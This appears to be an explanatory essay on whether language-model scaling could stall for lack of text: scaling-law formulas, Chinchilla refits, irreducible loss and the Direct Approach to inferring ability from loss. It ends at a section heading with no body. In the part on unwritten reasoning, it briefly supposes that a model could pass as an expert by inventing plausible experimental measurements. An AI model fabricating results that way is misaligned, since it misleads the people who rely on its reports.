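# Where scaling laws may stop delivering: the limits on language models if synthetic data and self-play fail

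## The argument that scaling could stall

A large language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. It can write an answer, an essay or a working program by picking a continuation, adding it to the passage and predicting again. For years developers improved these models mostly by scaling, which means making them larger and training them on more text with more computing power. A model's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, training text and computing power increase, so researchers can fit the curve on small models and estimate roughly how well a larger one will do.

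Scaling might produce systems that can do most intellectual work, or it might stall earlier because training text runs short and nothing good enough replaces it. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, set out both sides of this dispute at the end of 2023. Readers need only a few technical ideas to follow his argument.

### Tokens, loss and compute

Models read text in tokens, each usually a word or part of one. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text in which 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. The vocabulary contained 50,257 distinct tokens.

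In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model works through a very large body of text and predicts the next token at each position. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often many billions of them) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

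Loss measures how badly the model predicts. The penalty for a single prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. The penalty is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens would receive a penalty of 10.8 every time. The loss is the average of these penalties over a long stretch of text.

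A language model's prediction loss can never reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training would let a model reliably predict which name a novelist will pick for a new character. The loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data is called the irreducible loss. Only the rest, the excess loss, can shrink with scale, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that shrinkage. Loss falls slowly as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with ample data, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, would cut the loss by about 40 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that the slope differs between experimental regimes, and treats such a law as a local description of the data rather than a theorem.

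Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. Each token takes roughly six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because compute grows by multiplication, people count it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or an order of magnitude roughly every 17 months.

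After pretraining, models go through a second stage called post-training. One important method in this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect what human raters prefer, or it may come from a program that checks the result, for example by confirming that a number is correct or that code passes its tests. The second kind is called reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Pretraining uses up text that people have already written, whereas reinforcement learning needs problems and a reliable way to mark the answers, and the model generates the rest of the training data.

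### What "transformative" means

Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" while choosing priorities for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That definition leaves much to judgment, so he added tests of ability. AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition, or if it could perform, unaided and at a cost similar to employing people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. It could also qualify through technologies such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. He meant the term to be looser than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual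 task a person can. For example, a system that sped up science enormously but was poor at everything else could still be transformative.

Patel's debate is about transformative capability in a narrower sense, meaning the ability to automate most cognitive work, including AI research. AI research matters here because a system that can do it can help build its successor, even if scaling has by then become too expensive to continue. The definition covers only ability, so it leaves out the separate argument about how quickly firms and governments would put such a system to use.

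### The premises

Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, published on 26 December of that year, staged the dispute as a conversation between two invented characters, a believer and a skeptic, before giving his own view. He did not number the steps, but the case for a stall comes down to five premises:

1. Loss falls predictably as models, data and compute grow.
2. A model with low enough loss would have transformative capability.
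3. Reaching that loss takes far more text than people have written.
4. Only synthetic data or self-play could fill the gap.
5. If both fail, progress stalls well short of transformative capability.

Synthetic data is training text that a model has written or rewritten. Self-play is training in which a model makes its own tasks or opponents and learns from the results.

The believer defends premise 1 by pointing to past results. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how, shortly after training began, the company accurately forecast the final loss of GPT-4, its leading model that year, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The believer says that a trend that has held for eight orders of magnitude should hold for the next eight. That extrapolates somewhat further than the evidence supports, since OpenAI's forecast spanned about four. Kaplan and colleagues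 saw no sign of bending in their own data, but they also noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

The believer defends premise 2 by arguing that good prediction requires understanding. To predict the next paragraph of Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, a model needs some grasp of the gene-centred view of evolution, and to continue a new short story it needs some psychology. Training compresses a vast body of text into a limited number of parameters, and the believer argues that the best compression of a physics textbook is an understanding of the physics. The skeptic replies that this confuses a product of intelligence with the ability to make it. Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and someone else doesn't become more intelligent just by knowing it. Patel himself mostly sides with the believer here. He thinks a model that actually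 reached the irreducible loss would be smart enough to automate most cognitive work. But no real model reaches that loss, and premise 3 depends on the harder question of how close a model has to come.

The skeptic's version of premise 3 starts from an estimate that 10³⁵ FLOP would train a model able to write a scientific paper indistinguishable from a human one. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which sets out the framework behind such estimates, treats the result as a soft upper bound and puts the largest training run of 2023 at around 10²⁵ FLOP, ten orders of magnitude lower. Under the usual recipe for using compute efficiently, parameters and training text grow in proportion, so each would have to grow by five orders of magnitude. The skeptic concludes that training would take 100,000 times more text than there seems to be. (Elsewhere the skeptic puts the compute gap at nine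 orders of magnitude, which would make the text gap four and a half.) This assumes that the biggest models of 2023 had already used most of the good text available. The largest training run known to Epoch AI since then, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still more than eight orders of magnitude below the target.

Premise 4 depends on the word "only". The skeptic allows for several other remedies, such as more efficient algorithms, training on images and video as well as text, repeated passes over the same data, and presenting the data in a better order. Each gives a one-off gain, but the amount of text required keeps multiplying as compute does. A new kind of network might learn far more from each token, but the skeptic thinks this very unlikely. Getting from LSTMs, designed in the 1990s, to the transformers behind today's language models took more than twenty years, and closing the gap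 would take a bigger advance. This judgment about the odds of a discovery is less certain than the arithmetic before it.

### Would self-play work?

Premise 5 is conditional, and most of the debate in *Will scaling work?* is about whether the condition holds. The skeptic sees two obstacles. The first is that reasoning is hard to evaluate. AlphaGo mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, and the rules determined who won each game. A new piece of reasoning has no such final score, and language models in 2023 were bad at correcting their own reasoning. The second obstacle is the amount of compute required. Methods of this type usually search through a tree of possible steps and run the model at every branch. AlphaGo needed a huge amount of compute to search the moves of a single game, and a search over human thought in general would add to the compute that larger models already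 need.

The believer replies that self-play gets easier as the starting model improves. If a model completes a long mathematical proof once in a hundred tries, a hundred attempts will contain at least one success for training to reward about 63 per cent of the time. At one success in a million, the same hundred attempts would almost always contain none. As the success rate rises to ten in a hundred and then ninety, the model begins to solve harder problems and the process repeats. The model also does not need to judge its own work perfectly, as long as it is better at checking reasoning than at producing it. The believer adds that GPT-4 had been out for only eight months, so a lack of public results was weak evidence that the approach could not work.

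The skeptic answered that reinforcement learning had so far brought out abilities that models already possessed, and that nobody had shown a method that raised the underlying ability. Neither character could settle the point with the evidence available at the time. The believer relied on the confidence of researchers at the big laboratories, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told Patel that he did not expect data to be a blocker but would not explain why. The skeptic discounted this as the optimism of people with a financial or emotional stake, which was fair, although such people may also have relevant knowledge.

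The skeptic also has a more radical complaint, which is hard to reconcile with the five premises. By the essay's estimate, models had already taken in as much language as a person would in 20,000 years, and they still reasoned poorly. Perhaps two billion years' worth, which would supply the missing five orders of magnitude, would not be enough either, much as extra jet fuel will not take an airplane to the moon. If that is right, premise 2 is false, at least at any loss a real model could reach, and the shortage of text hardly matters. Testing the two worries requires different evidence, because synthetic data that worked would ease a shortage of text but might not fix a failure to generalise.

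### The doubt about benchmarks

The skeptic also doubts the tests people used to judge that scaling was working. The skeptic points out that models already beat people at next-token prediction, which nobody wants for its own sake. As evidence of wider progress, the believer cited steadily rising scores on standard tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. The skeptic picked MMLU questions at random and found items like who was president of the United States when Bill Clinton was born. A model trained on the internet can be expected to know that, so a high score may show little more than a good memory.

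On SWE-bench, which asks a model to make real changes to software, GPT-4 scored 1.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 4.8 per cent. The skeptic thought the pattern showed that models did well when recall was enough and failed when tasks were long or required difficult abstraction. Google's Gemini Ultra seemed to have used almost five times as much compute as GPT-4 for nearly equal scores, which looked like a plateau. The believer blamed Google's algorithms instead, and asked why models should hit a hard limit between mediocre and advanced reasoning when they had hit none before. The comparison covered two models from two companies and was consistent with both explanations.

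This doubt does not depend on the five premises. Even if text were unlimited and the loss kept falling, benchmark scores could keep rising without general ability improving.

### Patel's verdict

Patel gave a 70 per cent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would reach AGI by 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that the skeptic was right about language models and anything roughly like them. These figures leave out the possibility that the approach works but takes until after 2040. The 70 per cent also includes whatever researchers invent along the way, so it isn't an estimate for scaling alone. He thought success depended on self-play or synthetic data, without which "you're never gonna get anywhere near that platonic irreducible loss". He also warned that the laboratories had stopped publishing much of their research, and guessed that seeing the unpublished work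 would shorten his timeline.

Patel wrote the essay before the release of reasoning models, which are trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in written steps before they answer. The first, o1, came nearly nine months later. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that its performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning, under constraints that "differ substantially" from those of pretraining. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel objected that reinforcement learning had no public trend as clean as the one for pretraining loss. He expected AGI, which he now defined as the ability to completely automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, within a decade or two.

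The evidence has changed most on the condition in premise 5, since reinforcement learning with checkable rewards works at scale and model-written text has become a regular part of training. Models also now do well on most of the benchmarks the skeptic relied on, though it is unclear what those benchmarks measured. The supply of human text is still limited (premise 3). Premise 2 has not been tested directly, because no one has trained a model anywhere near the scale at which the skeptic's estimate would apply.

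## Scaling laws and irreducible loss

Premise 1, that loss falls predictably with scale, depends on formulas that researchers fit to many training runs, most of them small. The best-known formula divides a model's loss into three parts:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants estimated from experiments. E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. If a is 0.35, ten times as many parameters would divide the model-size term by about 2.2.

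### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When they varied one factor and kept the others ample, the loss fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, as a power law does. The loss was proportional to 1/N^0.076 when model size (N) was the limit, and to 1/D^0.095 when the amount of text (D) was. These formulas have no term for irreducible loss (E), so they imply that an infinite model trained on infinite text would have zero loss. The formulas for compute and data also contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats per token, so at least one of them must fail by that point.

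Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) added the constant E in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They mainly wanted to know how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They varied the length of training for models of fixed size, varied model size within nine fixed compute budgets, and fitted the formula above to all the results. All three methods suggested that parameters and text should grow in roughly equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text.

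The disagreement came partly from how the models were trained. Training adjusts a model's parameters by smaller and smaller amounts, and the best schedule for shrinking these adjustments depends on how long the run will be. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs, which made training on less text look worse than it needed to. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and beat it on a wide range of tasks.

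### The refit and a worked example

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked the constants two years later in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published figure. The published constants fitted these points badly, for two reasons. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, as Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed. Their paper had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

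| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The refit moved E from about 1.69 to about 1.82, an increase of roughly four standard errors. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The refitted constants imply about 20, in line with the other two methods.

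For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, N^0.348 is about 5,900, so the model-size term is 482/5,900, or 0.081. For its 1.4 trillion training tokens, D^0.366 is about 27,900, so the data term is 2,085/27,900, or 0.075. The predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or 1.97 nats per token. At that loss, the model assigns the correct token an average probability (geometric mean) of about 14 per cent. A model at the irreducible loss would assign it about 16 per cent.

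If no more text were available, a model ten times larger would cut the model-size term from 0.081 to 0.036, and one a hundred times larger would cut it to 0.016, but the data term would stay at 0.075. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 1.89, and almost half of Chinchilla's excess loss would remain. This is why a shortage of text matters so much to the argument for a stall. Halving the whole excess would take about 7.3 times as many parameters and 6.7 times as much text, and therefore 49 times the compute.

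### What E measures

In theory, E is the entropy of the next token given the text before it, which is the average loss a predictor would have even if it knew the true probability of every possible continuation. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that a model's expected loss is exactly this entropy plus a measure of how far its probabilities are from the true ones.

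The fitted E can be higher than the entropy of the data, because it also includes the loss from anything this family of models could not learn at any size. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) treated the two as equal only by assuming that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could match the data's distribution exactly.

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English by having people guess a text letter by letter and recording how many guesses they needed. For readers who had seen the previous 100 letters, he put the entropy between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Chinchilla's loss on ordinary web pages was 0.67 bits per byte, and a byte of English is roughly one letter. That is near the bottom of Shannon's range, but the comparison is loose because Shannon's alphabet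 had only 26 letters and a space, and Chinchilla could use much more than 100 letters of context.

The irreducible loss also isn't a single number for all language. It depends on at least three choices:

- **The text.** Chinchilla's loss ranged from 0.34 bits per byte on computer code to 1.11 on a collection of mathematics problems. These are measured losses rather than floors, but the floors differ too. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) cites earlier work in which each dataset had its own slope and its own irreducible loss.
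- **The tokenizer**, the program that splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, but there are fewer of them. The loss per token can therefore rise even though the model predicts the passage as a whole equally well.
- **The context length.** Earlier text contains clues, so a model that can see more of it has a lower floor. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, estimated how fast entropy falls as the context grows. On a collection of simple short stories, it fell roughly as 1/n^0.325, where n is the number of preceding tokens.

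### Why E is hard to pin down

Nobody has trained a language model with zero excess loss, so researchers have to infer E from the way the curve bends. Over the range that experiments cover, a higher E with a faster decline in excess loss produces much the same curve as a lower E with a slower decline. The two sets of Chinchilla constants show this trade-off, since the refit has both a higher E and a higher b. Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.23 nats with the original constants and 0.16 with the refitted ones.

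Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this ambiguity affects forecasts. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of that spread came from imperfect fitting, which a better search would reduce. But on artificial data, two fits that were both within 1 per cent of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

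Reading the training text more closely can't determine E either. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that a corpus shows which word the writer chose but not how many other words would have fit as well. Separating entropy from excess loss would require asking people which words fit. Henighan and colleagues found a floor on the loss for images of 8 by 8 pixels, which their billion-parameter models predicted almost perfectly. They could not get a meaningful estimate for language, even with data from GPT-3, the largest model they had results for.

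### Why E is not a ceiling on ability

Henighan and colleagues also tested whether models keep gaining ability as their loss approaches its floor. They trained models of increasing size to generate images, then trained the same models further to name the object in a picture. As model size increased, the loss on generating images levelled off near its floor, but the models kept getting better at naming objects. The last small improvements in prediction apparently contained a lot of useful information.

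Average loss over all tokens can easily hide an important improvement. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult deduction, and that a better model raises its probability of getting that token right from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The loss on that token falls from 4.6 nats to 0.01, but the average loss falls by less than 0.0005 nats. Conversely, a drop in average loss may come from better guesses about punctuation and web-page boilerplate.

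E also describes only how well a model can predict one particular body of text. The entropy of human writing doesn't limit how many problems a model can learn to solve through reinforcement learning.

### What a scaling law holds fixed

A scaling law describes how loss changes as training is scaled up, provided that the mix of training text, the type of network and the training procedure stay the same or change in a planned way with size. OpenAI successfully forecast GPT-4's final loss under roughly those conditions.

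A scaling law depends on how the training data is chosen. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compares ways of choosing web pages for training, using more than 500 models. Choosing pages that resembled standard benchmark questions gave the same benchmark accuracy as a strong existing filter with less than half the compute. The best filter also changed with scale, so a law fitted with one fixed filter would leave out the gains from adjusting it. Small models did best on the top 3 per cent of the text, while the estimate for models trained with a thousand times more compute was the top 30 per cent.

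The formula itself may also be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their results, so projections from the smallest models differed from projections from the largest. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula fits its original data well but predicts larger runs less accurately the further their compute exceeds that of the runs used to fit it. One possible weakness is that the formula adds separate terms for model size and amount of text, so the penalty for limited text is the same for small and large models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that when training repeats a small dataset, the penalty grows with model size.

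*Skaling* (2026) tests an alternative to Chinchilla's formula in which the two terms interact. On one large set of runs, the alternative cut prediction error by about two thirds for larger models and by more than half for longer training. It was barely better than Chinchilla's formula on the most distant predictions, although it did much better there when the fit used fewer runs.

Some conclusions from scaling laws are more reliable than the constants behind them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways, and the advice on balancing parameters and text held up. Forecasts of the loss at a distant scale are much less reliable. The skeptic in Patel's debate used a target ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest run of 2023, whereas a factor of 300 is only two and a half orders of magnitude. The general direction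 of the curve is well supported, but nobody can use it to estimate with any precision the compute needed for a particular loss that far away.

### Why loss might follow a power law

Most explanations of scaling laws start from the fact that a few words and patterns in language are very common and a huge number are rare. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model learns separate skills and facts, called quanta, starting with those most often useful.

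Suppose the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(1+s), where s is positive. A model that has learned the first n quanta still does badly wherever it needs a later one. Adding up the missing quanta gives an excess loss proportional to 1/n^s, which is a power law. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the exponent a equals s. Later quanta appear less often in text, so a model needs more text to learn them. If it needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the exponent b is s/(1+s), which is smaller than a.

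Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task out of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. Their networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was less clear in real language. In the Pythia family of language models, the loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, perhaps because most predictions draw on several quanta (discrete skills or pieces of knowledge).

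The predicted exponents don't fit well either. The theory predicts a b of about 0.26 from the refitted value of a, but the refit found 0.37. The original Chinchilla constants were closer to the theory, with a predicted b of 0.25 and a measured b of 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with longer training. The paper offers a rival model in which the two exponents are equal. That model is closer to the refit but fails in other cases.

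Other researchers have tried to derive the law from measurable properties of language. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) starts from Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. He derives from it how fast new words appear in a text, then how fast the text's total entropy grows, and finally a power law for loss. He notes that an existing formula, combined with measurements of real text, gives exponents of about 0.20 for data and 0.25 for parameters, while Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095 and 0.076. He adds that nobody seems to have derived the law for compute.

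*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives an exact scaling law for a much simpler model, which predicts each token from only the previous one. The law's predictions closely matched experiments on two collections of real text, but the model is very different from modern language models, which use much more of the preceding text.

Cagnetta and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. The link between two tokens weakens with distance, and a small dataset is too noisy to reveal the weak links. More text reveals links over longer distances, so the model can use more context and predict better. If the strength of the links falls as 1/n^β over a distance of n tokens, and entropy falls as 1/n^γ with n tokens of context, the data exponent should be γ/(2β). From their estimates of β and γ, they got exponents of 0.185 for a collection of short stories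 and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Models they trained from scratch closely matched these exponents, without any adjustment to the theory.

The test was small, however. Its models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time. Cagnetta and colleagues also leave open whether an undiscovered kind of network or training method could have a larger exponent. A larger exponent would help more than a one-off gain in efficiency, because the saving in text would grow with scale. Cutting the data term to a tenth takes about 540 times as much text when b is 0.366, but would take 100 times as much if b were 0.5.

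## Whether low enough loss would bring transformative capability

Premise 2 is that a model with low enough loss would have transformative capability, but a loss figure does not show how low is low enough. A model whose loss falls from 1.97 to 1.85 nats per token has improved, but those numbers don't show whether it could do a scientist's job. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed a way to infer a model's ability from its loss, called the Direct Approach. It is the best argument for premise 2 and the source of the skeptic's figure of 10³⁵ FLOP.

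Barnett and Besiroglu argue that if even a very good judge cannot tell a model's scientific papers from an expert's, the model must be able to do whatever writing such papers requires, because any mistake that an expert would not make would help the judge tell them apart. A model may pass for an expert over one sentence but not over a page, so they measure how much output a judge needs, on average, to identify the model. Their example is a chess program that a grandmaster can recognise only after 250 moves. Nearly all games end sooner, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster or better.

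### From loss to length

Suppose an ideal judge is trying to tell whether an expert or a model wrote a text. The judge starts with even odds and knows the exact probability that each would give to every possible next token. If the next token is one that the expert would write 20 per cent of the time and the model 10 per cent, the odds in favour of the expert double, which is 0.69 nats of evidence (the natural logarithm of 2). Some tokens favour the wrong author, but evidence for the right one adds up over a long text.

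The average evidence per token is the model's excess loss. Subtracting the irreducible loss from the model's loss on human text leaves the average of ln(true probability/model's probability), which is exactly what the judge has been adding up. (Strictly, this holds when the text is human. The figure for text by the model is slightly different, but the two converge as the model improves.)

To reach odds of 10 to 1, the judge needs ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, of evidence, so the expected number of tokens is about 2.3 divided by the excess loss. Chinchilla's excess loss is 0.157 with the refitted constants, so an ideal judge would detect it in about 15 tokens, which is shorter than most sentences. Liu's *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* points out that halving the excess loss doubles this length. Each halving also takes about 49 times the compute.

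With 10³⁵ FLOP, the refitted formula gives the lowest loss for a model with about 4 × 10¹⁶ parameters trained on about 4 × 10¹⁷ tokens of text. The excess loss would be about 0.00155, and an ideal judge would need about 1,500 tokens to tell the model's text from human text. That is shorter than the average scientific paper, which Epoch AI put at 5,600 tokens.

### The allowance for human judges

Real judges miss much of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a person needs than an ideal judge. Someone with a slowdown of 10 might notice only a tenth of the evidence, or notice all of it but give it a tenth of its proper weight.

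Nobody had measured the factor, so Epoch AI polled its own staff. The resulting distribution had a median of 53, with 70 per cent of the probability between about 10 and 290. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested an experiment to measure the factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90 per cent sure whether a person or a model had written it. Researchers would then compare their stopping points with those of an ideal judge.

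The training compute required depends heavily on the choice of slowdown. The table shows the compute, in FLOP, at which a 5,600-token paper would just pass if the judge stops at odds of 10 to 1.

| Judge's slowdown | Constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10³⁸ |
| 10 | 1 × 10³⁵ | 4 × 10³² |
| 53 | 2 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| 290 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ |

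The skeptic's figure of 10³⁵ corresponds to the original constants and a judge ten times slower than ideal. The median slowdown would have given a figure almost five orders of magnitude lower. The requirement at the bottom of the table is close to the compute OpenAI probably used for GPT-4. Barnett and Besiroglu's distribution also gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used. Since transformative AI had not arrived, they shifted the distribution upward.

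The length of text required is also a guess. Epoch AI's 80 per cent range was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and research may well require coherent thought over much more text than the finished paper. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant and described a stricter test, in which a judge would need several papers to tell the model from a talented scientist.

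The calculation also treats the fitted E as the true entropy of the text. The standard error of E in the refit is 0.03, about twenty times the excess loss predicted at 10³⁵ FLOP. If models levelled off 0.01 nats above the true entropy, perhaps because they could not see enough earlier text, an ideal judge could always tell their text from human text within about 230 tokens, however much compute went into training. The constants come from web text rather than scientific papers, and 10³⁵ FLOP is eleven orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla was trained with.

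### Why the result is an upper bound

A model could be competent without writing exactly like an expert, although any model that did write that way would have to be competent. A Go program can beat every human player with moves that no human would choose. Similarly, GPTZero, one of the commercial AI detectors that Epoch AI has tested, measures how surprising the word choices are and how much that varies, so a detector of this kind could flag a paper as AI-written even if every result in it were correct.

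The compute needed for perfect imitation may therefore far exceed what the work requires. Epoch AI called its result a "soft" upper bound, because someone may find a more efficient way to automate good reasoning than training a huge model to imitate it. It thought the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as models of this general type remained dominant. To allow for a possible overestimate, it multiplied the number of orders of magnitude above 10²⁵ by five sevenths. The same adjustment would lower an estimate of 10³⁵ to about 10³².

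Epoch AI then combined the adjusted requirement with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. The model gave a 57 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median date of 2029. Epoch AI warned readers not to take these outputs as its authors' overall view. Still, the outputs are far from the skeptic's conclusion, even though they come from the same framework.

### Compression and intelligence

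Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same task. A program that estimates the probability of each possible next token can give short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones, so a lower loss means a smaller file. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 nats corresponds to about 2.8 bits per token, compared with about 15 without compression.

The believer in *Will scaling work?* argues that good compression requires understanding, and gives a small example. Researchers trained a model on written records of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. They could then reconstruct the board position from the model's internal state. Tracking the position had apparently helped it predict the next move.

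The skeptic's distinction between a product of intelligence and the ability to make it applies here too, because the training procedure compresses the data and the model is only the result. The skeptic also doubts that training could find the most important ideas. Training improves a model in small steps, whereas Einstein had to find the right equations among alternatives that were all equally wrong. A child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, but a model must be trained on such an idea many times in many contexts.

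The distinction between stored knowledge and reasoning is fair, but it matters less as loss on new text falls. A model cannot have memorised a proof it has never seen, so to predict the next line it has to reason about where the argument is going. A model with almost no excess loss on new proofs would have to do a great deal of this reasoning.

Some reasoning is never written down, however. Mathematicians usually publish the finished proof and leave out the failed attempts, so a model could become very good at continuing proofs without learning how to look for one. Similarly, a judge who sees only the text of an experimental paper may not be able to tell whether anyone ran the experiment, so a model could pass by inventing plausible measurements. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for judges with tools and unlimited time, who could presumably repeat the experiment, but the calculation from loss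 covers only the text.

### Mistakes that an average can hide

A few decisive tokens barely affect average loss, so a model could have a very low loss and still fail at the hardest step of every problem. The Direct Approach partly addresses this by limiting the total error over a paper. To get past an ideal judge, a model can accumulate only about 2.3 nats of error in 5,600 tokens. Even if all of that error fell on one crucial step, the model would still give the right step a tenth of the probability that an expert would. If the expert were nearly certain of that step, twenty attempts would probably include it.

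The allowance for human judges weakens this answer considerably. With a slowdown of 53, the same paper could contain 122 nats of error, enough for 26 steps at which the model gives the right continuation only a hundredth of the expert's probability. A proof with that many weak points would probably be worthless. A good referee would not miss errors at random, because referees ignore slightly odd punctuation and check the argument. The compute required therefore depends on how much of the remaining excess loss comes from bad reasoning and how much from unusual style, and average loss doesn't separate the two.

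The absence of exceptional work is even harder to detect by this method. Suppose one expert paper in a thousand contains a major discovery, and a model writes the other 999 perfectly but never makes a discovery. It would be almost impossible to tell the model from an expert by reading a single paper. An ideal judge would have to read about 2,300 of the model's papers to reach 10-to-1 odds that the discoveries were missing. The Direct Approach is therefore a much better argument about ordinary research than about breakthroughs, although automating ordinary research alone could be transformative.

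### Whether human text sets a ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2023 that a model trained to predict human writing could become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a person can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product, followed by the two primes. To predict the primes, a model would have to factor the product, which is much harder than multiplying. Similarly, a scientist can copy a measurement from an instrument, but a model would need to know enough physics to predict it. A single model also has to predict the writing of chemists, lawyers and poets, most of whom could not do one another's jobs.

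This shows that the training goal has no ceiling at human ability, but not that a model will get past that level. No known method can practically factor a large enough number on an ordinary computer, and passages that require such factoring are so rare that predicting them correctly would hardly change the loss.

A model can also be good at predicting text without producing good text. A perfect predictor asked to continue a mediocre essay would write a mediocre ending, because that is the likely continuation. To get its best work, developers have to reward it for being right rather than typical, as reinforcement learning with checkable rewards does. The worry about a ceiling is therefore more serious for a model that has only been pretrained than for the systems companies now release.

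### Better than people at prediction, but not at work

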